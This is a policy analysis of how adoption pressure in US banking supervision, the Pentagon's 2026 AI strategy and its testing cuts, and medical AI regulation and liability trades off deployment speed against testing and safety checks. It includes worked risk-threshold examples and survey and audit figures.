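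In April, the agencies also promised to ask the public about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) said this request for information would come "in the near future", but there was no clear sign of it by early December.

Instead, on 4 November, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for reviewing "super intelligence". Following a recent executive order, the OCC uses this term for AI in general, not just for the superhuman systems that Bostrom discusses. The framework has sixteen components, including testing, human approval, cybersecurity and recovery from failures. The OCC suggests stronger controls where a failure would do more damage. It notes that a simple rule-based agent able to start payments could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. Sorting systems by the damage they could do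 is better than sorting them by technique, which is the basis for SR 26-2's exclusions.

Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) describes a framework under which a bank may, for example, document before deployment when a system would need human review or suspension, and test how it would contain a failure. These details are useful, but nearly everything in the framework is something a bank "may" do. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. The framework also comes from only one of the three agencies.

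State regulators, who supervise about 79 percent of American banks, had already moved in the same direction. In September, their umbrella group published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use to inspect AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*).

For generative and agentic AI, the April change looks more like a gap that supervisors have begun to fill than a settled decision to accept less protection. For conventional models, it gives banks lasting permission to check less. Nobody seems to have published figures on how many validations banks carried out before and after April, how long they took or how many models they stopped, so we can't tell how many banks have used that permission.

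### The duties that remain

A bank using an excluded system must still obey the law and operate safely and soundly. If an AI agent discriminates against borrowers or leaks their data, the bank can't defend itself by saying the agent wasn't a "model". Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that banks must face the risks of these systems even if rapid progress makes definitive guidance impractical.

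These general duties give a supervisor grounds to act after something has gone wrong, but they don't tell a bank what evidence to collect beforehand. They may also matter less than they used to. The OCC has revised its standards for supervisory criticism and enforcement to focus on problems that materially affect a bank's safety or legal compliance, according to Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement*. Bowman said the Federal Reserve was prioritizing matters that lead to a bank's failure. A chatbot that gives thousands of customers wrong advice could do them real harm without threatening the bank's survival.

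Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat asked regulators to drop policies that make it harder to criticise banks, because those policies could obstruct oversight of AI risks. State attorneys general also want Congress to reverse course on agentic AI, according to *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026).

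The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complains that bankers must sort out agentic AI for themselves. It cites a 978 percent rise in American lawsuits related to generative AI between 2021 and 2025. That figure is weak evidence about banks because it doesn't separate them from other defendants. The count also started from a very low base, since hardly anyone was using generative AI in 2021.

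### Did fear of slow adoption cause the change?

Several documents link model checks to slow adoption. In October 2025, the Consumer Bankers Association (CBA), a lobby group for retail banks, answered a White House request for comments on AI. It asked the government to clarify the guidance on model risk and promote an "innovation-centric approach" to it, in order to "encourage broader AI adoption" (CBA, 2025). In December, the OCC warned that banks that invest too little in innovation may face "material risks" to their long-term performance, according to regreport.info's *OCC system risk report emphasizes innovation; economic, cyber risks eyed* (2025). The OCC was therefore treating a failure to modernise as a risk four months before it and two other agencies rewrote the guidance.

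In a speech ten days after the new guidance, Bowman said that supervisory guidance "should not be a barrier" to new tools, and that she expected other risk-management practices to "support adoption" of generative and agentic AI. The speech is the clearest official link between the exclusion and a wish for more adoption. Campbell (2026) reports in *Bowman* that in July she also favoured lighter oversight of low-risk AI.

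But the agencies had other reasons to rewrite the guidance. Orrick describes complaints that examiners applied it more rigidly than intended, especially at small banks. In 2025, the OCC told community banks that they did not have to validate models every year. It called this the first step in a wider review of model risk management for banks of all sizes, according to *OCC Updates Exam Policies to Reduce Burdens for Community Banks*. The agencies had also been asking about AI since at least 2021, when they requested views on how banks controlled it and what made it hard to adopt (ABA Banking Journal, *Agencies Seek Information on Banks' Use of AI, Machine Learning*).

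The content of SR 26-2 fits the complaints about cost better than a fear of slow adoption. The $30 billion figure, the exemption for simple spreadsheet calculations and the looser rules on validators' independence would make sense even if AI didn't exist. If the agencies had mainly wanted banks to adopt AI faster, they could have exempted machine-learning models for fraud and lending, which banks already know how to use, but they kept those models in. The looser wording makes them easier to deploy, but it does the same for an old-fashioned credit score.

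The agencies probably excluded generative and agentic AI partly because they wanted faster adoption, and that wish certainly influenced how Bowman presented the exclusion. It's much less likely to explain the other changes, since the agencies would probably have relaxed the 2011 guidance even if nobody had called non-adoption a risk.

### What supervisors can measure

To find out whether weaker checks are doing harm, supervisors would need to know which systems banks use and how often they fail. Few have data even on which systems banks use. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed 130 central banks and financial authorities, 350 financial firms and more than 140 AI suppliers. *Global regulators trail banks in AI as Mythos raises oversight concerns* (Reuters, April 2026) reports that only 24 percent of the authorities collected data on the industry's use of AI, and that 43 percent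 had no plans to start within two years. The Cambridge researchers called this an "empirical blind spot".

The survey doesn't show how good the data are in the 24 percent. An authority might know that 60 banks use AI for lending without knowing how many of them tested it properly. It could then press the slowest banks to catch up, but it couldn't tell whether the fastest had skimped on testing.

In Hong Kong, the HKMA compares two figures that seem to measure missing checks directly. More than half of financial institutions use AI in risk functions, but fewer than a third, as mentioned earlier, have fully integrated model governance, which would cover business units, risk and compliance staff, and auditors. If both figures describe the same institutions, more than a third of those using AI in risk functions lack fully integrated governance.

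The figures are weak evidence, however. The HKMA gives no source, sample or date for them. It refers to "financial institutions", not Hong Kong banks, so the figures may come from the plans that banks filed or from a survey elsewhere. A bank without a "fully integrated" framework might still validate every model carefully. And because there is no earlier figure for comparison, the figures can't show that governance has got worse.

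Hong Kong's supervisor, the HKMA, asks institutions to adopt board-approved statements of how much AI risk they will accept, monitor models for bias and declining performance, and test difficult scenarios every year. The OCC tells examiners in its framework that banks do not have to define separately how much AI risk they will accept. The HKMA puts more direct pressure on banks to adopt AI than the American agencies do, yet it also asks for more specific checks. A supervisor can evidently press for adoption without relaxing its expectations about testing.

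Since April, American supervisors have also begun asking about AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that by October they were asking whether banks could control increasingly autonomous systems. A bank that has cut back its written procedures may therefore still have to explain its AI to an examiner.

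Anand and colleagues also describe a hack on South Korean banks in which the attacker probably used AI tools, according to the security company CrowdStrike. But the attack came from outside the banks, in a country where the American guidance doesn't apply, so it isn't evidence of whether American banks now test their own systems less. Even a complete record of American failures would be hard to interpret so soon, because if a bank approved a faulty lending model in May 2026, it might take a year or two for borrowers to default in unusual numbers.

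## Speed targets and waivers in the US military

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, sent senior commanders and officials an AI strategy for the Department of War. He told them to treat moving too slowly as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". The Pentagon's leaders plan to give new AI systems to the troops early, so that they get feedback within days instead of waiting a year or two to find out whether a system works. Unlike most of what bank supervisors had written, the strategy consisted of orders, several with deadlines and some with budgets at stake.

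### One answer for every system

AI researchers use "alignment" to mean how well a system's behaviour matches what people intend. Hegseth doesn't define the term, so he could be referring to problems ranging from a chatbot that ignores half an instruction to a weapon that picks the wrong target.

Hegseth's sentence makes no distinction between the two kinds of system described here, but the threshold formula does. If a tool that fills in travel forms does twice as much harm when it fails as it does good when it works (*B* = 1 and *H* = 2), the threshold is 1/3, or 33 percent. For a targeting system whose failure does 99 times as much harm as its success does good, the threshold is 1 percent. If each has a 10 percent chance of a serious fault, waiting is the greater risk for the travel tool and deploying is the greater risk for the targeting system.

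He may have been exaggerating on purpose, to hurry officials who fear blame for a failure much more than for a delay. That is a reasonable aim, but the people testing weapons received the same instruction as the people buying office software.

### What the Pentagon counts

The strategy set up seven "Pace-Setting Projects". One, GenAI.mil, gives the department's three million staff access to commercial AI models. Another, Agent Network, develops AI agents to help manage battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out an attack. Each project's intended users had to give a first demonstration within six months. Each project's leader reports monthly on how quickly it deploys and how long its operations take. The services and commands each had to choose at least three more projects, which the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) ranks by speed and impact.

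The ranking gives project leaders a reason to ask to skip tests before release, although it doesn't authorise anyone to skip them. Three more weeks of testing lower a project's speed immediately, while any faults the testing prevents might not have affected the project's measured impact for months.

The CDAO must also arrange with suppliers to make new models deployable within 30 days of public release, and buyers must treat this as a primary criterion. Read literally, the order requires only the ability to deploy within 30 days, so the CDAO could comply and still reject a bad model. But even a well-founded rejection would not count as a success on a measure of deployment speed.

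The 30 days also start again with every release. If three suppliers each released six models a year, testers would face eighteen deadlines a year. That might be manageable for a writing assistant, because much of the testing can run automatically. An agent that helps plan attacks is harder to test, because testers need to see how officers behave when they use it, and a new model may make mistakes that those officers haven't learned to look for. Still, a long review keeps soldiers on the old model, which has known faults that the new one may correct.

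Future funding and decisions about which tools to retire will depend mainly on usage and effect on missions. Congress still sets the department's budget, so these measures affect only the money officials request or are free to move. Usage is some evidence of safety when people are free to stop using a tool, because they tend to abandon one that keeps giving them wrong answers. But a commander whose funding depends on usage has reason to order staff to use the tool, and high usage then shows only that they obeyed. A count of failures would help, but Hegseth didn't require one.

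Finally, Hegseth ordered a budget review of military exercises that do not "meaningfully incorporate" AI and autonomous systems. The review may not lead to cuts. The order mainly affects units' ability to stop using a faulty system, since they can switch it off only if their members can fight without it, and exercises without AI are a good place to practise. Commanders could maintain that skill by running exercises in which the AI fails halfway through, which would presumably still count as incorporating it.

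### What the Pentagon may waive

Hegseth wants officials to "eliminate blockers", and the list that follows includes *test and evaluation*, the military's formal checking of whether a system works and is safe. This could mean removing whatever slows the tests down or removing the tests themselves, and an official in a hurry could cite it for either. The drug lag involved the same difference, between clearing a queue and cutting a trial short.

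A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement that doesn't come from a statute, and can refer other obstacles to more senior officials. It could therefore waive any part of the safety margin that rests on the department's own rules. Some waivers would do little harm. For example, if one office has already approved a program's cybersecurity, a second office that uses the program in the same way gains little by repeating the review.

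Hegseth set no expiry date for waivers and didn't ask the board to check what happened after granting them. He did require any office that denies a CDAO request for data to justify the denial within seven days. Emil Michael, the under secretary who set up the board, also receives the monthly speed reports and has publicly championed GenAI.mil. American bank supervisors warned in 2011 against giving a model's validators a stake in its launch, and the same concern applies to a board that decides which tests a project may skip.

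The main limit on the board is that it can waive only non-statutory requirements. Federal law requires operational testing of major weapons programmes before full production, so the board can't waive that testing. But many AI tools are not major weapons programmes, and the best-known rule on autonomous weapons is not a statute.

That rule is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and that senior officials review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* dates the directive to 2012, and *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reports that its core survived the 2023 revision. The department can rewrite the directive without Congress. Whether the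 board could waive it is less clear, because the Deputy Secretary issued it and the under secretary who set up the board is subordinate to the Deputy Secretary.

The U.S. Congress' *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* requires notice when the department waives the directive, but doesn't prevent the waiver. Military lawyers also review new weapons under another departmental policy. No board can waive the law of war, but a lawful weapon can still be unreliable.

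In June the Senate Armed Services Committee endorsed a draft that would put much of this beyond the board's authority by making it law. Under the draft, as described in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and return it to manual control, and the system would have to record how it selected targets. The draft would also legally require the directive's review process and set criteria for testing. The committee also urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology, so it evidently considered wide use compatible with strict checks.

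### From the Pentagon to the fleet

The services took up the strategy quickly. Air Force Secretary Troy Meink introduced his department's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* by telling every leader to dismantle barriers and calling successful execution "not optional". But Navy and Marine Corps officials at a conference in San Diego described the services as struggling to balance speed with safety, according to MeriTalk.

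In July the acting Secretary of the Navy, Hung Cao, released a seven-page plan that repeats Hegseth's comparison of the two risks almost word for word. GovCIO Media & Research's *Navy CTO* reports that the plan's main measure of performance is "mean time to effect", which tracks how quickly the Navy turns data into results in battle. Because this measures only speed, a fast system that sent missiles to the wrong place would score well unless someone also checked its accuracy.

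The plan moves decisions about risk "to the lowest level", according to Ocean News & Technology's *Navy Approves AI & Data Strategy to Strengthen Maritime Superiority*. A ship's officers know their circumstances better than an office in Washington, and may need to decide while an enemy is jamming their communications. But they see only their own ship's failures, so if a fault affects one engagement in a hundred, most crews will never see it and may reasonably conclude that the system works.

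Cao also ordered the creation of an "AI War Council" by the end of 2026. DefenseScoop's *SECNAV Hung Cao unveils plan for Navy* (2026) reports that the council will approve in advance some wartime changes to the rules on data sharing, secrecy and AI deployment. Deciding before a war gives officials time to think, which they may not have once it starts, but they will know less about how the systems perform under attack. The council could reduce that problem by naming, when it approves a change, the incidents that would cancel the approval.

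### The White House memorandums

On 5 June, President Trump ordered all the national security agencies to adopt AI faster, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He wants staff to have access to the most advanced models "without delay". Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets the order as a shift in priority from governance to speed.

The order is nonetheless more balanced than Hegseth's strategy. It doesn't treat delay as worse than failure, and it requires "rigorous" measures, including testing, to make sure systems are reliable and people can control them. Agencies had 120 days to submit standard test methods for review, and a plan for more computing power should include an AI test range if Congress provides the money. But Trump didn't require agencies to wait for the new test methods before fielding a system.

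The White House also wants contracts or other measures to ensure that no supplier can disable a system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval. Requiring approval would stop suppliers from quietly replacing a model after testing, a problem that banks also face. The ban on disabling systems would protect soldiers from losing a tool during a mission, but a supplier that discovered a dangerous fault couldn't shut the system down alone.

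The order contains a well-designed waiver, although not for testing. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the new policy. An agency head can grant an exception for at most a year and must personally report it in writing within 30 days. Hegseth could have attached similar terms to his board's waivers.

Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update Directive 3000.09 and told it to review the directive every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the annual review is the directive's first fixed revision cycle. Regular revision could tighten the rules as officials learn about failures, or loosen them each time a rival fields a new system. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argued for clearer definitions but against a wholesale rewrite.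 By early December, there was no clear sign that the update had been issued.

Trump's order also cancelled the guidance and the *National Security Memorandum on AI* it accompanied, which President Biden had signed in October 2024. Biden had also wanted faster adoption and warned that the United States could lose ground to rivals if it moved too slowly. But the memorandum's companion framework prohibited some uses outright, such as removing people from critical steps in a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

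Under the formula's threshold, a large enough delay penalty *D* justifies almost any risk, but a ban stays in place however large *D* is. Bans therefore work well for the few failures that nobody could reverse, but poorly for ordinary software, where the right decision depends on the odds. The Senate committee's draft would restore one such ban by law, forbidding the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

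Civil-liberties advocates think the new order has too few protections. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) says it "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy. This criticism is more about surveillance and rights than reliability, and it could apply even to a system that passed every reliability test.

### Fewer people to check the weapons

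In May 2025, more than seven months before the AI strategy, Hegseth cut the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. The office gives Congress and the Pentagon an independent view of whether weapons work. According to the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), the cut would save more than $300 million a year and remove functions that did not help the department deploy the best systems rapidly. The office was to keep only the functions that statute required, and the later board may similarly waive any requirement not set by statute.

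GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit by what is now the Government Accountability Office, gives the number of authorised civilian posts:

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
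| Front office and unassigned | 17 | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives a higher starting figure of 126 posts, 106 of them filled. By either count, the office lost most of its civilian staff and later regained some posts.

The office's oversight list also shrank, from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Some programmes had ended or merged, and the office decided that others no longer needed oversight. The 2024 list works out to about 3.0 programmes per post in May 2025, and the shorter list to about 3.8 per post in January 2026. The workload per post therefore rose by more than a quarter, even though the list had shrunk by about a third.

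Staff told the auditors that they had more programmes, or programmes in fields they didn't know well. They thought this made troops more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings. The end of a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months. But GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes, and the military services still run their own tests.

The Pentagon's test office oversees few of the programmes that use the "middle tier of acquisition", a route for fielding new equipment faster by skipping some of the usual steps. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that in February 2026 the office was monitoring 15 of roughly 110 such programmes, although it had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand this work. Staff feared that the services could use the route to avoid certain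 tests. GAO raised the question of whether Congress should explicitly require oversight of these programmes.

This is firm evidence that the Pentagon has less capacity to check its weapons, and speed was one of the official reasons for the cut. It is weaker evidence about AI, because the audit covers weapons of all kinds and the cut came too early for the AI strategy to have caused it. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*, former defence officials said that a smaller office could speed up fielding but risk losing independent oversight. In an August letter to Hegseth published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), members of Congress called the cut "costly and reckless" and complained that he had still given no analysis to justify it.

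Meanwhile, the department has asked Congress to cut the test office's budget by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. The Senate committee's draft would make the same office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work against enemies who adapt. If Congress adopted both, the office would have to do some of the department's hardest testing with a third of the money.

### A million and a half users

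The Pentagon's best-known adoption figure comes from GenAI.mil. According to DefenseScoop, Michael said in June that 1.5 million people were using it, up from 80,000 in December 2025. That is a rise of 1,775 percent, but the platform opened in December, so the starting figure was bound to be low. The share of staff is more informative, and Rogelberg (2026), in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use*, puts adoption at under 50 percent.

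DefenseScoop reported that staff had also created 100,000 agents on the platform by April, and it described users' early reactions as mixed. That total presumably includes any agents that staff built and never ran again.

These figures show that the department can give a huge workforce access to commercial AI within months. They don't measure how often the answers were right, how much time people saved or how many mistakes they caught. A fast rollout is easy to defend for paperwork, because a person can usually read a draft before sending it and correct it afterwards. It would be much more worrying if the use of AI to select targets grew as fast, and a single count of users doesn't show which kind of use is growing.

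Neither the adoption figures nor the GAO audit ties a particular AI failure to the January strategy. The audit documents a loss of oversight, and its warning about faulty weapons is a prediction by the staff who remain. To blame the strategy for a failure, an investigator would need to know what the system did, which tests its developers skipped or shortened, and whether a speed target or waiver was the reason. A soldier who sees a drone hit the wrong building may not know whether the cause was the software, bad intelligence or an operator's mistake.

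The Senate committee's draft would create a store of data on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, and the House Armed Services Committee's draft includes a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Data on near misses would be especially useful, because they are more common than disasters and could reveal a fault before it kills anyone. If the Pentagon's leaders saw this data alongside the monthly rankings, they could tell whether the fastest projects were also failing more often.

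### Lives lost by waiting

Supporters of speed argue that delay kills soldiers. Michael says that "speed defines victory in the AI era", according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*. According to Trump's order, AI can protect troops and reduce civilian deaths by making attacks more precise, while America's competitors keep deploying their own systems with little regard for human oversight. Cao cites this year's fighting, in which naval forces have shot down hundreds of drones and missiles launched by Iran and its allies. Defences that worked last month can become less effective when an enemy changes tactics.

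Air defence is probably the best case for this argument. Suppose an enemy launches 200 drones at a fleet over a 30-day month, and the current software stops 90 percent of them, so 20 get through. An update would stop 95 percent, letting 10 through, but it has a one-in-ten chance of a hidden fault that would cut its success rate to 60 percent, letting 80 through. Installing it at once lets through an average of 17 drones (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 80). Waiting the whole month for perfect assurance lets through 20, so the untested update is the better choice.

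A short test does better than either. Suppose a one-week test, about a quarter of the month, would reveal the fault. During that week the old software lets 5 drones through. Afterwards the fleet uses the update if it is sound and keeps the old software if it isn't, which lets through an average of 11 a month, or about 8 in the time remaining, for a total of about 13. With these numbers, testing saves ships if it takes less than 20 days, and a three-week test would be slightly worse than no test.

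The example supports Hegseth's impatience with long reviews, but it doesn't support deciding in advance to favor speed. The best choice depends on how long the test takes and how likely it is to find something. If the Pentagon spent more on testers, simulators and test ranges, it could shorten the test and still find the same problems. Hegseth's strategy includes Ender's Foundry, a project to speed up simulation, which may do more for both speed and safety than any of his rankings.

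The example also leaves out what happens when a defence system fires at the wrong target. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot used an older kind of automated software than today's AI, but its crews had only seconds to decide whether to trust it, and a faster system makes that problem worse.

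Senator Ruben Gallego raised this danger a week after Trump's order. Gallego (2026) warned Hegseth that a hurried revision of the autonomy directive could endanger American troops and their allies, and asked how he would protect them if the revision shortened testing. The Office of Senator Gallego listed his questions, including how the new directive would prevent friendly fire and whether the Pentagon had considered that an enemy might deliberately provoke an accident. If an enemy made an American weapon hit a town in an allied country, the United States might lose its bases there.

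Soldiers also kill people by mistake without AI. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, argues for human judgment by drawing on his service as an Army Ranger, including a 27-hour firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. A more accurate machine might have saved some of the people soldiers have killed by mistake, so critics should compare AI with real soldiers rather than perfect ones. But accuracy only helps if soldiers are willing to use the machine. A crew that has seen its air defences fire at a friendly aircraft may switch them to manual control, and the fleet then loses the speed that the early release was meant to provide.

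## Adoption pressure and liability in medicine

Health authorities in the United States and Britain have pushed AI adoption less forcefully than the Pentagon. None appears to fine hospitals or cut doctors' pay for not using AI. Instead, they encourage its use with strategies, payments and lighter regulation. The closest thing to a penalty for not using it may eventually come from the courts.

### Encouragement from Washington and London

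In December 2025, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which oversees Medicare and the FDA, published its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy*, mainly for its own operations. HHS calls for a "try-first" culture among staff. For medical care and public health, it suggests measuring how long tools take to deploy and how widely each site adopts them. HHS lists these measures for "tracking and incentivization" but doesn't explain what the incentives would be.

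The strategy also has firmer safeguards than Hegseth's. For "high-impact" AI, which could significantly affect people's health or rights, HHS plans minimum standards that include testing before deployment, independent review, monitoring and safe shutdown of systems that don't comply. The strategy suggests counting completed reviews and corrective actions as well as adoption. But it mentions incentives only in the list that includes speed and adoption, so a manager might reasonably conclude that those measures matter more.

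Later that month, HHS requested public comment on how to speed up the use of AI in clinical care, saying it wanted to ensure that the promise of AI was "not diminished through inertia". The Reserve Bank of India's committee had used "inertia" to describe banks' reluctance, but HHS was complaining about the government's own slow payment systems. It asked which rules to change, how to test AI tools and what to do about liability, and it imposed no duty on anyone. HHS promised in the headline of its press release (2025) to "deflate" health costs, although it conceded in the request that paying for new treatments rarely reduces net spending.

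HHS came closest to calling delay a harm at a follow-up event in June, recorded in its *Accelerating the Adoption of Clinical AI* (2026). Arman Sharma, an HHS AI official, said new tools "actually have to be adopted". The closing slide included a prediction that AI would make care accessible and affordable, followed by the line "The timing is up to us." The speakers discussed regulation and research but not payment.

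One project presented there is an AI agent for heart failure that could diagnose patients and change their prescriptions. ARPA-H, an agency that funds risky medical research, is supporting the agent and a separate system to supervise such agents, and plans randomised trials in hospitals. Haider Warraich, the cardiologist in charge, said that almost half of American counties have no cardiologist. For patients in those counties, the alternative to an imperfect AI may be no specialist at all, which makes the benefit *B* in the threshold formula much larger than in a city with good hospitals.

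Medicare mostly rewards adoption. In 2020 it agreed to pay hospitals up to $1,040 per patient, for a limited period, when they used a particular AI tool to detect strokes. Its ACCESS programme, planned to run for ten years from July 2026, pays for technology-supported care of chronic conditions, and full payment depends on patients' results. A clinic can earn that money with or without AI, so the programme doesn't reward buying a tool that fails to help. Medicare still cuts payments to hospitals that fall short on electronic records, as it has since the HITECH Act, but those rules don't require AI.

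British ministers have made a similar argument. The *10 Year Health Plan for England* (2025) blames outdated technology for wasted staff time and poor care, and sets out an aim for the National Health Service (NHS) to lead the world in using AI. It also plans "innovator passports", so that a product that has passed one NHS organisation's checks would not have to repeat them at the next. This would mostly reduce delays, though a second hospital still needs to check that the product works with its own patients and equipment.

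A stronger British measure is the plan to extend mandatory funding to some devices and digital products. When the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) recommends a drug through its main appraisal process, the NHS must normally fund it within about three months. If NICE recommended an AI tool in the same way, hospitals would have to make it available. This would put pressure on slow adopters, but only after NICE had examined the evidence. The NHS has also been willing to slow hospitals down. In June 2025, while promoting AI note-taking tools, it warned hospitals against using those that didn't meet its standards.

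### Software that no longer needs review

The FDA has made adoption easier by reducing what it checks. Under a 2016 law, software that advises doctors is not a medical device, and so needs no FDA review, if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or continuous signals such as heart traces. It must work from ordinary medical information, make recommendations to a health professional without directing the decision, and let the professional check the reasons behind them.

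Until January 2026, the FDA treated software as a device if it gave a single recommendation instead of a list of options, as FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* explains. Under its *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency won't enforce its requirements on such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions hold. For example, the software could name one antibiotic for a doctor to consider, based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. As recently as January 2025, the FDA had defended some of the positions it has now relaxed, according to the National Law Review.

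Under the new policy, a doctor's check during use replaces some of the evidence required before release. Its weakness is that it relies on the software correctly identifying when there is only one good option. If the software misses a second suitable antibiotic, the doctor sees no list that might bring that drug to mind.

The FDA still regulates software that predicts a heart attack or stroke within the next 24 hours, AI that reads scans, and software that advises patients directly. It doesn't consider a doctor's check adequate for urgent decisions, because the doctor is unlikely to have time to make one. It has, however, narrowed the safety margin for some slower decisions in which a doctor can, at least in principle, stop and think.

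### The tugs without radios

In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges up the American east coast when a gale sank two of the barges. Radio stations had broadcast warnings of the storm, but neither tug had a working receiver, and few tug companies supplied them. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court still held the tugs' owners at fault. Judge Learned Hand wrote that an entire trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". Common practice is evidence of reasonable care, but the court decides what care was required.

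A patient could use the same reasoning to argue that a hospital was careless not to have an available, affordable AI tool that would have caught the disease, even if most other hospitals didn't have it either. After the first successful lawsuit, every other hospital would know that going without AI could cost it money, without any legislature having to pass a law.

The comparison with tugs has limits. A radio receiver was cheap and did almost no harm when it failed, so *H* was close to zero and the threshold formula would have favoured installing one even if it often broke down. An AI tool can cause harm when its false alarms lead to needless biopsies, or when a doctor relies on its all-clear instead of looking again. Judge Hand's reasoning therefore applies best to tools that have good evidence of benefit and can do little harm.

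Doctors also have a protection that tug owners lacked. American courts have traditionally judged them by what competent colleagues do, so a doctor who follows ordinary practice is usually not liable. The best-known exception is *Helling v. Carey* (1974), in which Washington State's Supreme Court held eye doctors negligent for not testing a young woman for glaucoma. Experts on both sides agreed that the profession didn't routinely test patients under 40, but the court held that this was no excuse because the test was so simple, inexpensive and harmless. Other courts have rarely followed the decision, but in 2024 the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law influence judges, endorsed a standard of reasonable care that leaves more room to question professional custom. English judges can likewise reject a common medical practice if it has no logical basis.

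No reported decision in either country appears to hold a doctor negligent simply for not using AI, so such liability is still a prediction by lawyers. Courts have decided cases about injuries from medical software, but mostly about software that somebody did use.

Under the traditional rule, a hospital without a tool would face little penalty while few others use it, because it is following custom, but the penalty would grow quickly once most of them do. Suppose a lawsuit would then cost the hospital 20 units and the chance of losing one is 5 percent. The expected penalty is 1 unit, which raises the threshold in the earlier example from 5 to 10 percent, although the tool hasn't improved.

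Adoption metrics can therefore affect liability. If officials persuade most hospitals to install a tool before anyone knows whether it helps, they may also make it the customary practice against which courts judge other hospitals. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, a judge must at least ask whether the device was worth having. A court that looks only at custom might penalise a hospital that tested the tool, found it poor and sensibly turned it down.

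### What mock jurors decided

Juries decide many American malpractice cases, so researchers have tested how ordinary people judge doctors who have AI advice. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) had a representative sample of 2,000 American adults each read one of four stories in which a patient was harmed. The stories varied in whether an AI system recommended standard or unusual treatment and whether the doctor accepted the advice.

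When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged doctors more leniently if they had accepted the advice. When it recommended unusual care, participants did not show similar leniency to doctors who rejected the advice and gave standard care. The researchers concluded that liability was unlikely to discourage the use of AI and might even encourage it.

Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, put a missed diagnosis before 1,334 American adults. A radiologist had overlooked either a brain bleed or a lung cancer, and participants read different accounts of what an AI system had found. These were the shares who sided with the patient:

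| What participants read | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI found it, but the radiologist did not | 72.9% | 78.7% |

A radiologist who missed something the AI had found was clearly worse off than one who had no AI. When the AI had missed it too, the radiologist was slightly better off than one without AI, but the difference could have been due to chance.

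On these figures, a radiologist is more likely to lose a trial over a missed bleed if an AI flagged it, but the AI may also prevent many misses. If a radiologist working alone missed 100 bleeds and every one led to a trial, the radiologist would lose about 56 trials, at a rate of 56.3 percent. If an AI flagged 80 of those bleeds and the radiologist acted on 60 of the flags, the radiologist would still miss 40 bleeds, 20 flagged and 20 unflagged, and would lose about 25 trials. The AI would reduce the number of lost trials as long as the radiologist acted on at least 17 of the 80 flags.

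The two experiments are good evidence about ignoring AI's advice, but much weaker evidence about not having AI at all. Neither tested the situation in *The T.J. Hooper*, since participants weren't asked to judge a hospital that had decided against AI its neighbours used. A direct test would add that detail to the story and see whether more participants sided with the patient.

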